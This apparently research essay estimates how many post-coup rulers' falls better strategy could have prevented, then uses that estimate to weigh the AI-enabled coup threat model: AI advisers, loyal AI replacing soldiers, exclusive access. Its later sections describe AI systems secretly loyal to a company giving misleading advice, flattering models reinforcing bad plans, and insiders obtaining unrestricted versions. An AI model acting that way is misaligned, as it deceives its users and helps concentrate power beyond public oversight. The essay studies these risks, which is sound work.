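As before, 60 of the 102 rulers who made a mistake fell, and so did 40 of the 98 who did not. But among rulers in similar positions, a mistake raised the risk of falling by only a few percentage points. If nobody had made a mistake, about 96 of the 100 who fell would still have fallen, 67 of them weak rulers and 29 strong. The share of failures attributable to mistakes is therefore 4% instead of 18%.

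The remedy is to compare rulers who began in similar positions. The researcher could group them by how they took power, whether the country was at war, whether a party older than the regime supported them, and how recently there had been another coup. How a ruler took power is especially important because Sudduth and Bell found that rulers who overthrew a whole regime were several times safer than those who left it in place.

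The researcher must measure a ruler's starting position on the day of the seizure or soon after. If a ruler alienates his officers in the second month, he will be weak by the sixth. Comparing him with others who were weak in the sixth month would hide the harm his mistake did.

Confounding can also work the other way. Rulers who feel secure may take less care, and so blunder often but survive. The simple comparison would then make mistakes look less dangerous than they are, and comparing rulers in similar positions would raise the estimated share of failures that better strategy could have prevented.

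Some weaknesses never appear in a dataset, such as a rumour about the ruler's health or a secret agreement among three colonels. Coders who don't know how each reign ended could estimate the ruler's chances on his first day, and the researcher could group rulers by those estimates. The researcher can then calculate how strong any remaining hidden factor would have to be to explain the link between blundering and falling. In the table, 69% of the rulers who blundered held weak positions, compared with 31% of those who did not, and a weak position more than doubles the risk of falling. A factor of that strength was enough to remove most of the 18%. Given Sudduth and Bell's result, some factors are clearly that strongly related to the risk of falling, but it is not clear that they are as closely related to blundering.

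### Whether the person in charge matters at all

Economists have tried to separate the effects of leaders from those of their circumstances without judging any decisions. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, compared economic growth before and after national leaders died in office of natural causes. The timing of such a death has little to do with the economy, so if growth then changes unusually sharply, the change of leader is a likely reason. They found that leaders affect growth, most of all in autocracies, where fewer constraints limit a leader's power.

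This gives some support to the view that a ruler's choices have consequences, but it does not supply a preventable share. Jones and Olken studied economic growth, not survival in office. Their method also compares one leader with another, who may have different goals as well as different skills, whereas the benchmark adviser keeps the same ruler and changes his choices. Finally, a ruler's rivals can respond to his moves in ways that an economy cannot.

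Easterly and Pennings accept in *Leader Value Added* that leaders matter for growth in general, but point out that Jones and Olken's finding tells us little about any particular leader. Coders therefore can't use it to support a claim that a given ruler fell through his own fault.

In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) test whether leaders matter using all leaders, not just those who died. They measure how much of the variation in an outcome, such as yearly growth, follows the dates when leaders changed. Then they shuffle the order of leaders within each country, keeping the length of each leader's term, and measure again. They repeat this many times to estimate how well the dates would fit by luck alone. If the real order fits better than nearly all the shuffled ones, they conclude that some leaders were better than others.

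By this test, world leaders influence their economies, and again the influence is greater in autocracies. Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect firm performance, but clear evidence that sports coaches affect team results. Coaching may be the closest of these to a struggle for power, because opponents respond to what a coach does. But a coach leads a team through many games under fixed rules, while a new ruler may face only one serious challenge.

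Economists still disagree about part of this. Berry and Fowler report that Easterly and Pennings found that differences between leaders explain at least as much variation in growth in democracies as in autocracies. *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context*, by Smith and Gray, extends the shuffling test to pre-modern rulers, which may add evidence from periods when few institutions limited rulers.

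The shuffling test can't measure skill at staying in power because it assumes that the timing of leadership changes is unrelated to the outcome, and here the outcome is a leadership change. Berry and Fowler also stress that they cannot estimate any individual leader's effect with confidence.

Chance deaths of advisers might still be useful. If new rulers who lost a trusted chief adviser to illness or accident fell much more often than similar rulers whose advisers lived, that would be evidence that good advice keeps rulers in office, and coders wouldn't have to decide what counts as a mistake. There may be too few such cases for a firm answer, and some of the advisers might also have commanded troops or had their own followers, so their deaths could have weakened rulers in ways unrelated to advice.

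### Reporting a range

Chance alone makes the attributable share of 18% uncertain. If we treat the 200 rulers as a random sample from a larger group, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 31%. Four times as many rulers would narrow it to about 11% to 25%, but there may not be that many. Sudduth and Bell's list has 234 clear seizures, so a real study would have about as many rulers as the example.

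The researcher should choose the main estimate before anyone codes a case. A good choice would be to compare rulers in similar positions, using codes from people who had not seen the endings and correcting for the error rates found in the tests on coders. In the example, combining the two starting positions with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 gives an attributable share of 6%.

Because nobody knows the exact error rates, the researcher next states a believable range for each one, draws values from those ranges thousands of times, recalculates the share each time, and reports the middle 90% of the results. Each round should also resample the rulers, so that the final range accounts for chance. Some draws will be impossible and should be dropped. For example, coders found mistakes in a third of the fallen rulers who had started in a strong position. With a specificity of 0.6,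 they would wrongly find mistakes in 40% of blameless rulers, so that value can't be right for this group.

Negative results should stay in the range. A share of −5% means that, under those assumptions, rulers who blundered fell slightly less often than the others. Rounding such results up to zero would make the average too high.

The case-by-case judgements of p and q provide a second estimate, which the study should print beside the one from the comparison with survivors. If the coders put the average preventable part at 39% while the comparison gives 6%, the coders are probably too optimistic about the courses that nobody took. Alternatively, the rulers without a serious mistake may have performed far below the benchmark adviser's standard. Rereading the survivors' files would help to show which explanation is right.

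The published result should state the observation window, the benchmark adviser and the standard for a serious mistake, and include the raw counts so that readers can apply their own error rates. For the invented rulers, the result could read: "Of the rulers who fell, 60% had made a serious mistake. We attribute about 6% of the falls to such mistakes, and between 0% and 23% under other assumptions about coding errors and starting positions. These estimates do not allow for chance."

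## What the share implies for the value of an AI adviser

Even at 23%, the highest figure for the 200 invented rulers, good advice could not have prevented most of the falls. This is relevant to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more capable than top human experts could let a small group, or even one person, seize a country, including an established democracy.

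They see three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI company could build systems that secretly serve him after the army has bought them. And a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves, including its skill at strategy. They write that a leader with that advantage could win elections by large margins, form valuable alliances and remove checks on his power while plausibly denying it. They are describing AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025.

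The preventable share can test only the part of this argument about advice. An adviser here is a system that supplies information and recommendations to a ruler who still governs through the same officers, ministers and police.

### What perfect advice could add

Imagine that 100 people seize power, that 50 of them fall within five years, and that 23% of those falls were preventable. Perfect advice would have kept 11 or 12 more rulers in office. In general,

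gain in survival = failure rate × preventable share

The average gain from advice equals the preventable share times the failure rate. If advice changes a new ruler's chance of falling from p to q, the average gain is the average of p − q. The preventable share is the total of p − q for all new rulers divided by the total of p, because rulers with a high p turn up more often among the fallen. The failure rate is the average of p, so multiplying it by the share gives the average of p − q.

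If half of new rulers fail and better strategy could have prevented 7% to 23% of those failures, perfect advice would raise the survival rate from 50% to between 53.5% and 61.5%. The 7% to 23% range comes from the invented comparison, under different assumptions about coding errors.

Real advice would add less. If an AI catches 80% of the mistakes and the ruler heeds half of the warnings, the advice prevents 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the preventable falls, a gain of 1.4 to 4.6 points.

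| Preventable share | Perfect advice, 50% fail | Imperfect advice, 50% fail | Perfect advice, 21% to 33% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3.5 points | 1.4 points | 1.5 to 2.3 points |
| 23% | 11.5 points | 4.6 points | 4.8 to 7.6 points |
| 39% (the generous reader's average for the three cases) | 19.5 points | 7.8 points | 8.2 to 12.9 points |
| 74% (Treisman's count of mistakes, misread as a preventable share) | 37 points | 14.8 points | 15.5 to 24.4 points |

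The last column uses Goemans's five-year estimates for irregular entrants. When fewer rulers fall, an adviser has fewer to save.

The 40% is a rough estimate. It assumes that rulers heed the warnings that matter as often as the ones that don't, but those who blunder worst may listen least. It also leaves out false alarms. If the preventable share is 15%, for example, 7.5 of the 50 falls are preventable and the imperfect adviser saves three rulers. If its false alarms also lead two of the 50 rulers who would have survived to abandon a sound course and fall, the net gain is one ruler in 100.

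Past rulers had advisers too, and p reflects whatever help they gave. The formula therefore measures what an AI would add to the advice a ruler already gets from ministers, relatives and spies.

### How good AI is at political judgement

Forecasting is probably the best-measured skill that a political adviser needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them in accuracy. On questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, a system from Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median.

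Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although teams do better. Some of the market questions were about football and the weather. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, also correlated 0.994 with the market prices it was given, which suggests that it copied them.

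*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how far copying the market price could explain the results. Of 527 entrants, human and AI, none reliably beat the market price they had received, and 442 scored worse than it. A would-be autocrat's adviser would have no such price to copy, because no market covers what a few colonels are planning.

The newest comparison, which does not depend on old human forecasts, is reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. AI has quickly become roughly level with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

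A ruler deciding whether to dismiss a general needs to know his chance of being removed if he does and if he doesn't. Alexander (2026) calls these conditional forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AI still trailed the best superforecasters.

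An accurate conditional forecast can still be bad advice because of confounding. If rulers mostly dismiss generals when they are already in danger, a dismissal will predict a fall even where it does no harm. Alexander describes one company that tries to isolate the effect of a choice by combining many conditional forecasts, but no study has tested how well that works. The institute is now experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows, which they can't do with real events such as those in Baghdad in July 1968.

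AI forecasters also depend on what they can read. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one that cited 212 sources to answer a question about the common cold. A coup plot leaves few public traces, so an AI is better placed to correct a ruler's reasoning than to discover what his officers are hiding. If most rulers who fell were poorly informed rather than poor at reasoning, an AI would also need good intelligence from spies to catch 80% of their mistakes.

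A ruler in a crisis also needs advice that keeps up with events. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which models revised their forecasts inconsistently and too cautiously when new evidence arrived. That would be a serious weakness in a week like Castillo's last in office.

The best evidence that an AI adviser could help comes from an experiment with 991 people, described in *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). An assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved the accuracy of human forecasts by 24% to 28%, and today's models are much stronger. However, forecasters are used to changing their minds to improve their scores, and a ruler may not be.

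There is less evidence about negotiation and strategy. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain in private and nobody can enforce a promise. It finished in the top tenth of players who had taken part in more than one game. The result suggests that AI can bargain well when promises can't be enforced, as in a ruling coalition, but Cicero's skill did not make anyone's promises enforceable.

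In the podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson said from memory that recent studies of AI persuasion were surprisingly strong. He expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer at once and the model can learn from it. A political plan may take years to succeed or fail, and even then it is hard to tell whether the plan caused the outcome.

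### Whether a ruler would take the advice

Little evidence supports the assumption that rulers heed half of the warnings. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, observes that clever, technically skilled people keep repeating claims that a quick question to an AI would refute, and he doubts that better AI will change this much. He admits to some of the same reluctance. When two AI forecasters put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, which his own movement is working for, at 1% and 2.2%, he decided that the question was probably beyond what they could forecast. A ruler who is warned that his plan to close parliament will fail has at least as strong a motive to decide that his case is special.

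A ruler might trust an AI more than a minister. Astral Codex Ten predicts that people will accept a precise probability more readily from an AI than from a person, and will be less likely to suspect the AI of taking sides. That could matter a great deal in a palace. When Saddam Hussein warned al-Bakr about al-Tikriti, he was removing a rival and had a command to gain, motives an AI does not have.

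Forethought warns that an AI system secretly loyal to someone else could give its users misleading strategic advice. A ruler who relies on a foreign company's system would have a problem similar to the one he has with his generals, because he cannot enforce the company's promise that the system serves him.

Flattery could be a bigger problem than disloyalty. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it had become too eager to please. Alexander writes that, at worst, a current chatbot will work out a user's opinion from past conversations and repeat it. An autocrat usually has plenty of people doing that already. If the AI does the same, it will catch well under 80% of mistakes, and it may make a ruler more confident in a bad plan. The size of the effect would depend on the product, since a company can train a model to disagree.

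The AI might also refuse to help. Forethought recommends that developers train models to follow the law, to refuse to assist with coups, and to keep logs that people review for suspicious patterns. It concedes that a single conversation may reveal little, because some of what a would-be autocrat needs looks like lobbying or ordinary politics. A president who asks whether his defence minister is popular with the army may have good reasons. Refusals would probably stop the crudest requests but do less to stop a sitting leader who asks for help one reasonable step at a time. Senior people at an AI company or in government might also be able to demand a version without the restrictions.

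### Rivals with the same adviser

The formula changes the ruler's choices and holds everyone else's fixed, but a rival general can consult an AI too. Some rulers survive only because their opponents blunder, so the preventable share has a counterpart, the share of survivals that better-advised rivals would have ended.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI advice to rivals brings down 10% of the rulers who would have survived without any AI. Among 100 new rulers, 50 would have survived, so the advice brings down five. Perfect advice to the rulers saves between 3.5 and 11.5 of the other 50. The net effect lies between a loss of 1.5 rulers and a gain of 6.5. It could be worse for the rulers, since a general who learns how quickly his position is weakening has more reason to strike at once.

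Forethought accepts that different actors could keep each other in check if everyone had access to the same capabilities, and it recommends sharing general strategic ability widely for that reason. It worries about exclusive access. So the value of an AI adviser to a would-be autocrat depends heavily on how far his AI capabilities exceed his rivals' and for how long.

Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are currently only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. That lead is a tenth of the observation window, but it could still matter because so many removals come in the first year.

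A longer lead is possible in other fields. In 2026 Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability, and gave selected companies early use of it for defence. *The coup that arrived early* treats this as a sign that the danger described in the Forethought report has arrived. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* praises the defensive programme but objects that one company decided who could take part, and expects similar capabilities to reach competitors and eventually open models. Mythos is a real case of exclusive access, but hacking is very different from advice about generals.

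Davidson and his co-authors argue that even a six-month gap could matter. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI starts to do most AI research, systems a few months apart could differ greatly in ability. This is their strongest argument against assuming that rivals will have equally good advice, and evidence from past coups cannot refute it.

Even if a ruler and the plotters used the same software, they would have different information. The ruler has police reports and intercepted messages, while the plotters know their own plans. If the security service has joined the plot, an adviser that reasons perfectly from its files will still recommend the wrong thing.

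### Options that no historian listed

Coders can credit the benchmark adviser only with courses of action that they or their sources have thought of. A superhuman adviser might find others, and the formula would then set the ceiling too low.

If such an adviser could save a quarter of the rulers whom the benchmark adviser could not, a preventable share of 23% would rise to 0.23 + 0.25 × 0.77, or 42%. The gain would be 21 points instead of 11.5. The only limit on this gain that applies to every adviser is the failure rate, since advice cannot save more rulers than would otherwise have fallen.

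Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, doubted in 2025 that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that their solutions to important open problems in mathematics changed his mind. If AI can find a proof that generations of mathematicians missed, there is some reason to think it may also find a political settlement that a colonel missed in 1968.

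Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, make the opposing case that people are already close to the best possible performance at some tasks because the outcomes depend so much on chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander usually disagrees with them but says he has not found a decisive refutation of this prediction. Recent results fit it, since AI has caught up with the best human forecasters without clearly passing them. If AI does much better than them in the next year or two, Kapoor and Narayanan will have been wrong about forecasting, and their view of persuasion will look weaker.

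The argument applies especially to falls that chance decided. Even an adviser who knows the odds perfectly will lose, on average, one in ten sound gambles that each have a 90% chance of success.

Intelligence is limited in a different way when the parties cannot rely on each other's promises. In the first invented example, no adviser could find a schedule of payments that satisfied both the ruler and the general, because none exists. A superhuman adviser might look beyond payments, for example to a third party whom both men trusted to guarantee the general's future. Coders cannot rule out such a solution in every real case, so an adviser better than they are might have prevented some falls that they class as commitment failures.

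### More attempts and better attempts

The ceiling applies to a fixed group of rulers. Better odds might tempt more people to try to consolidate power, and the number of lasting autocrats could then grow much faster than the survival rate.

Suppose that 10 people seize power and five of them last. If better strategy could have prevented 23% of the failures, perfect advice would raise each person's chance of lasting from 50% to 61.5%. If those odds attract three more people, 13 seizures produce eight lasting rulers. The survival rate has risen by 11.5 points, but the number of lasting rulers has risen by 60%. Better odds for the original ten account for only about 1.2 of the three additional rulers, and the rest come from the newcomers. There are still five failures, so a researcher who counted only failures would notice no change.

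Better odds could tempt more people to attempt a consolidation. Someone might go ahead if the chance of success times the prize exceeds the chance of failure times the penalty. At a 50% chance of success, the prize has to be larger than the penalty. At 61.5%, it only has to be more than 63% as large (0.385/0.615). Nobody knows how many more people would try, because that depends on how many would-be autocrats see the prize as worth between 63% and 100% of the penalty.

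The newcomers would probably do worse than the original ten, because people in strong positions already had reason to try. A frank adviser would also discourage some attempts, including hopeless ones like Castillo's. If many attempts come from people who overrate their chances, honest AI could reduce the number of attempts, while flattering AI would increase it.

The preventable share also leaves out the roughly half of coup attempts that fail at the start, since their leaders never ruled. If half of the successful leaders then last five years, one attempt in four produces a lasting ruler. Perfect advice after the seizure would raise that to 31%. If advice also raised the success rate of the seizure itself from 50% to 60%, an invented figure for illustration, the result would be 37%.

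There is some reason to expect an AI adviser to help. In his interview with AXRP, Davidson describes Naunihal Singh's theory that most soldiers in a coup want to end up on the winning side, so the result depends largely on what they expect one another to do. If so, judging those expectations correctly would help the plotters. It would also help a government trying to stop the coup, but a study of that benefit would need its own list of failed attempts and its own estimate of the preventable share.

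### AI that does more than advise

The ceiling does not cover uses of AI that would change the ruler's position rather than his choices. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators currently need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings. If AI did that work, the ruler would have fewer allies to reassure and fewer promises to make, so the commitment problem would shrink.

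A technology that prevented commitment failures could matter more than good advice. In the invented set of 100 coded falls, 20 were commitment failures. If half of new rulers fail, preventing every such failure would add 10 percentage points to the survival rate, about as much as perfect advice would at a preventable share of 23%. The gain would be larger if commitment failures are more common than that.

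Davidson's own argument rests mainly on loyal AI systems. Asked whether a leader with exclusive access to advanced AI could stage a coup without loyal AI systems throughout the state, he said it was "a lot less clear". He thought the most obvious use of the advice would be to help get loyal systems into place. A leader who already controlled an obedient robot army would not need brilliant strategy. So most of the Forethought argument would hold even if advice could help only a little.

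However, the transition could be dangerous for the ruler. Replacing soldiers with machines would weaken their general even more than the reorganisation that provoked a coup in the first example. Officers who saw automation coming would have strong reason to act before it arrived. Forethought worries about cases in which they would not see it coming, because the build-up is secret or a war makes it look necessary.

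Monitoring is a more modest change, and governments already use AI for it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that strengthen coercion or weaken accountability in different kinds of regime. It finds the same features under democratic and authoritarian governments, including mass data collection and gaps in oversight, and notes that the systems need not be advanced or even very accurate. These systems are tools for watching and controlling people, so their spread is not evidence that governments take strategic advice from AI.

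Surveillance helps a ruler less with his own coalition than one might expect. Jie (Jason) Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Journal of Democracy, 2026) argues that "seeing is not enforcing", because the people who carry out the repression can shirk, defect or disobey. Research by Jason Anastasopoulos and Lian, summarised in the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, similarly argues that authoritarian AI is less powerful than it is usually portrayed, and that it does not remove a dictator's uncertainty.

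Monitoring tells the ruler whether his general is plotting, but it does nothing to stop the ruler from breaking his word to the general. An AI auditor that both men trusted might prevent some rebellions that start from a false suspicion of cheating, but a ruler who owned the auditor would find it hard to convince anyone that it was honest.

### Attempts in rich democracies

The estimate is based almost entirely on past seizures of power, most of which took place in countries quite unlike the ones Forethought worries about. Forethought notes that mature democracies rarely experience even an attempted coup, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be. Davidson told AXRP that he finds it more plausible that an elected leader would gradually remove the checks on his power, as happened in Venezuela and, more recently, Hungary.

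Where attempts rarely succeed, a gain that is small in percentage points can greatly increase the danger. Suppose that 95% of attempts in a rich democracy fail and that only 10% of those failures are preventable. Perfect advice would add 9.5 points to the success rate, less than the 11.5 in the main example. But the rate would nearly triple, from 5% to 14.5%, while in the main example it rises by less than a quarter, from 50% to 61.5%.

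Better strategy may add less for elected leaders who attempt a self-coup, since most of them already succeed, at least at first. If 20% fail and 23% of those failures are preventable, perfect advice would raise their success rate by less than five percentage points. The larger effect would come from any additional leaders the advice tempted to try.

Either set of figures could be wrong for the country in question. A president with millions of supporters, a loyal party and courts full of his appointees is in a different position from an officer who has just launched a coup, and few cases in the datasets resemble his. The formula would still hold for such presidents, but a researcher would have to re-estimate both inputs from far fewer cases.
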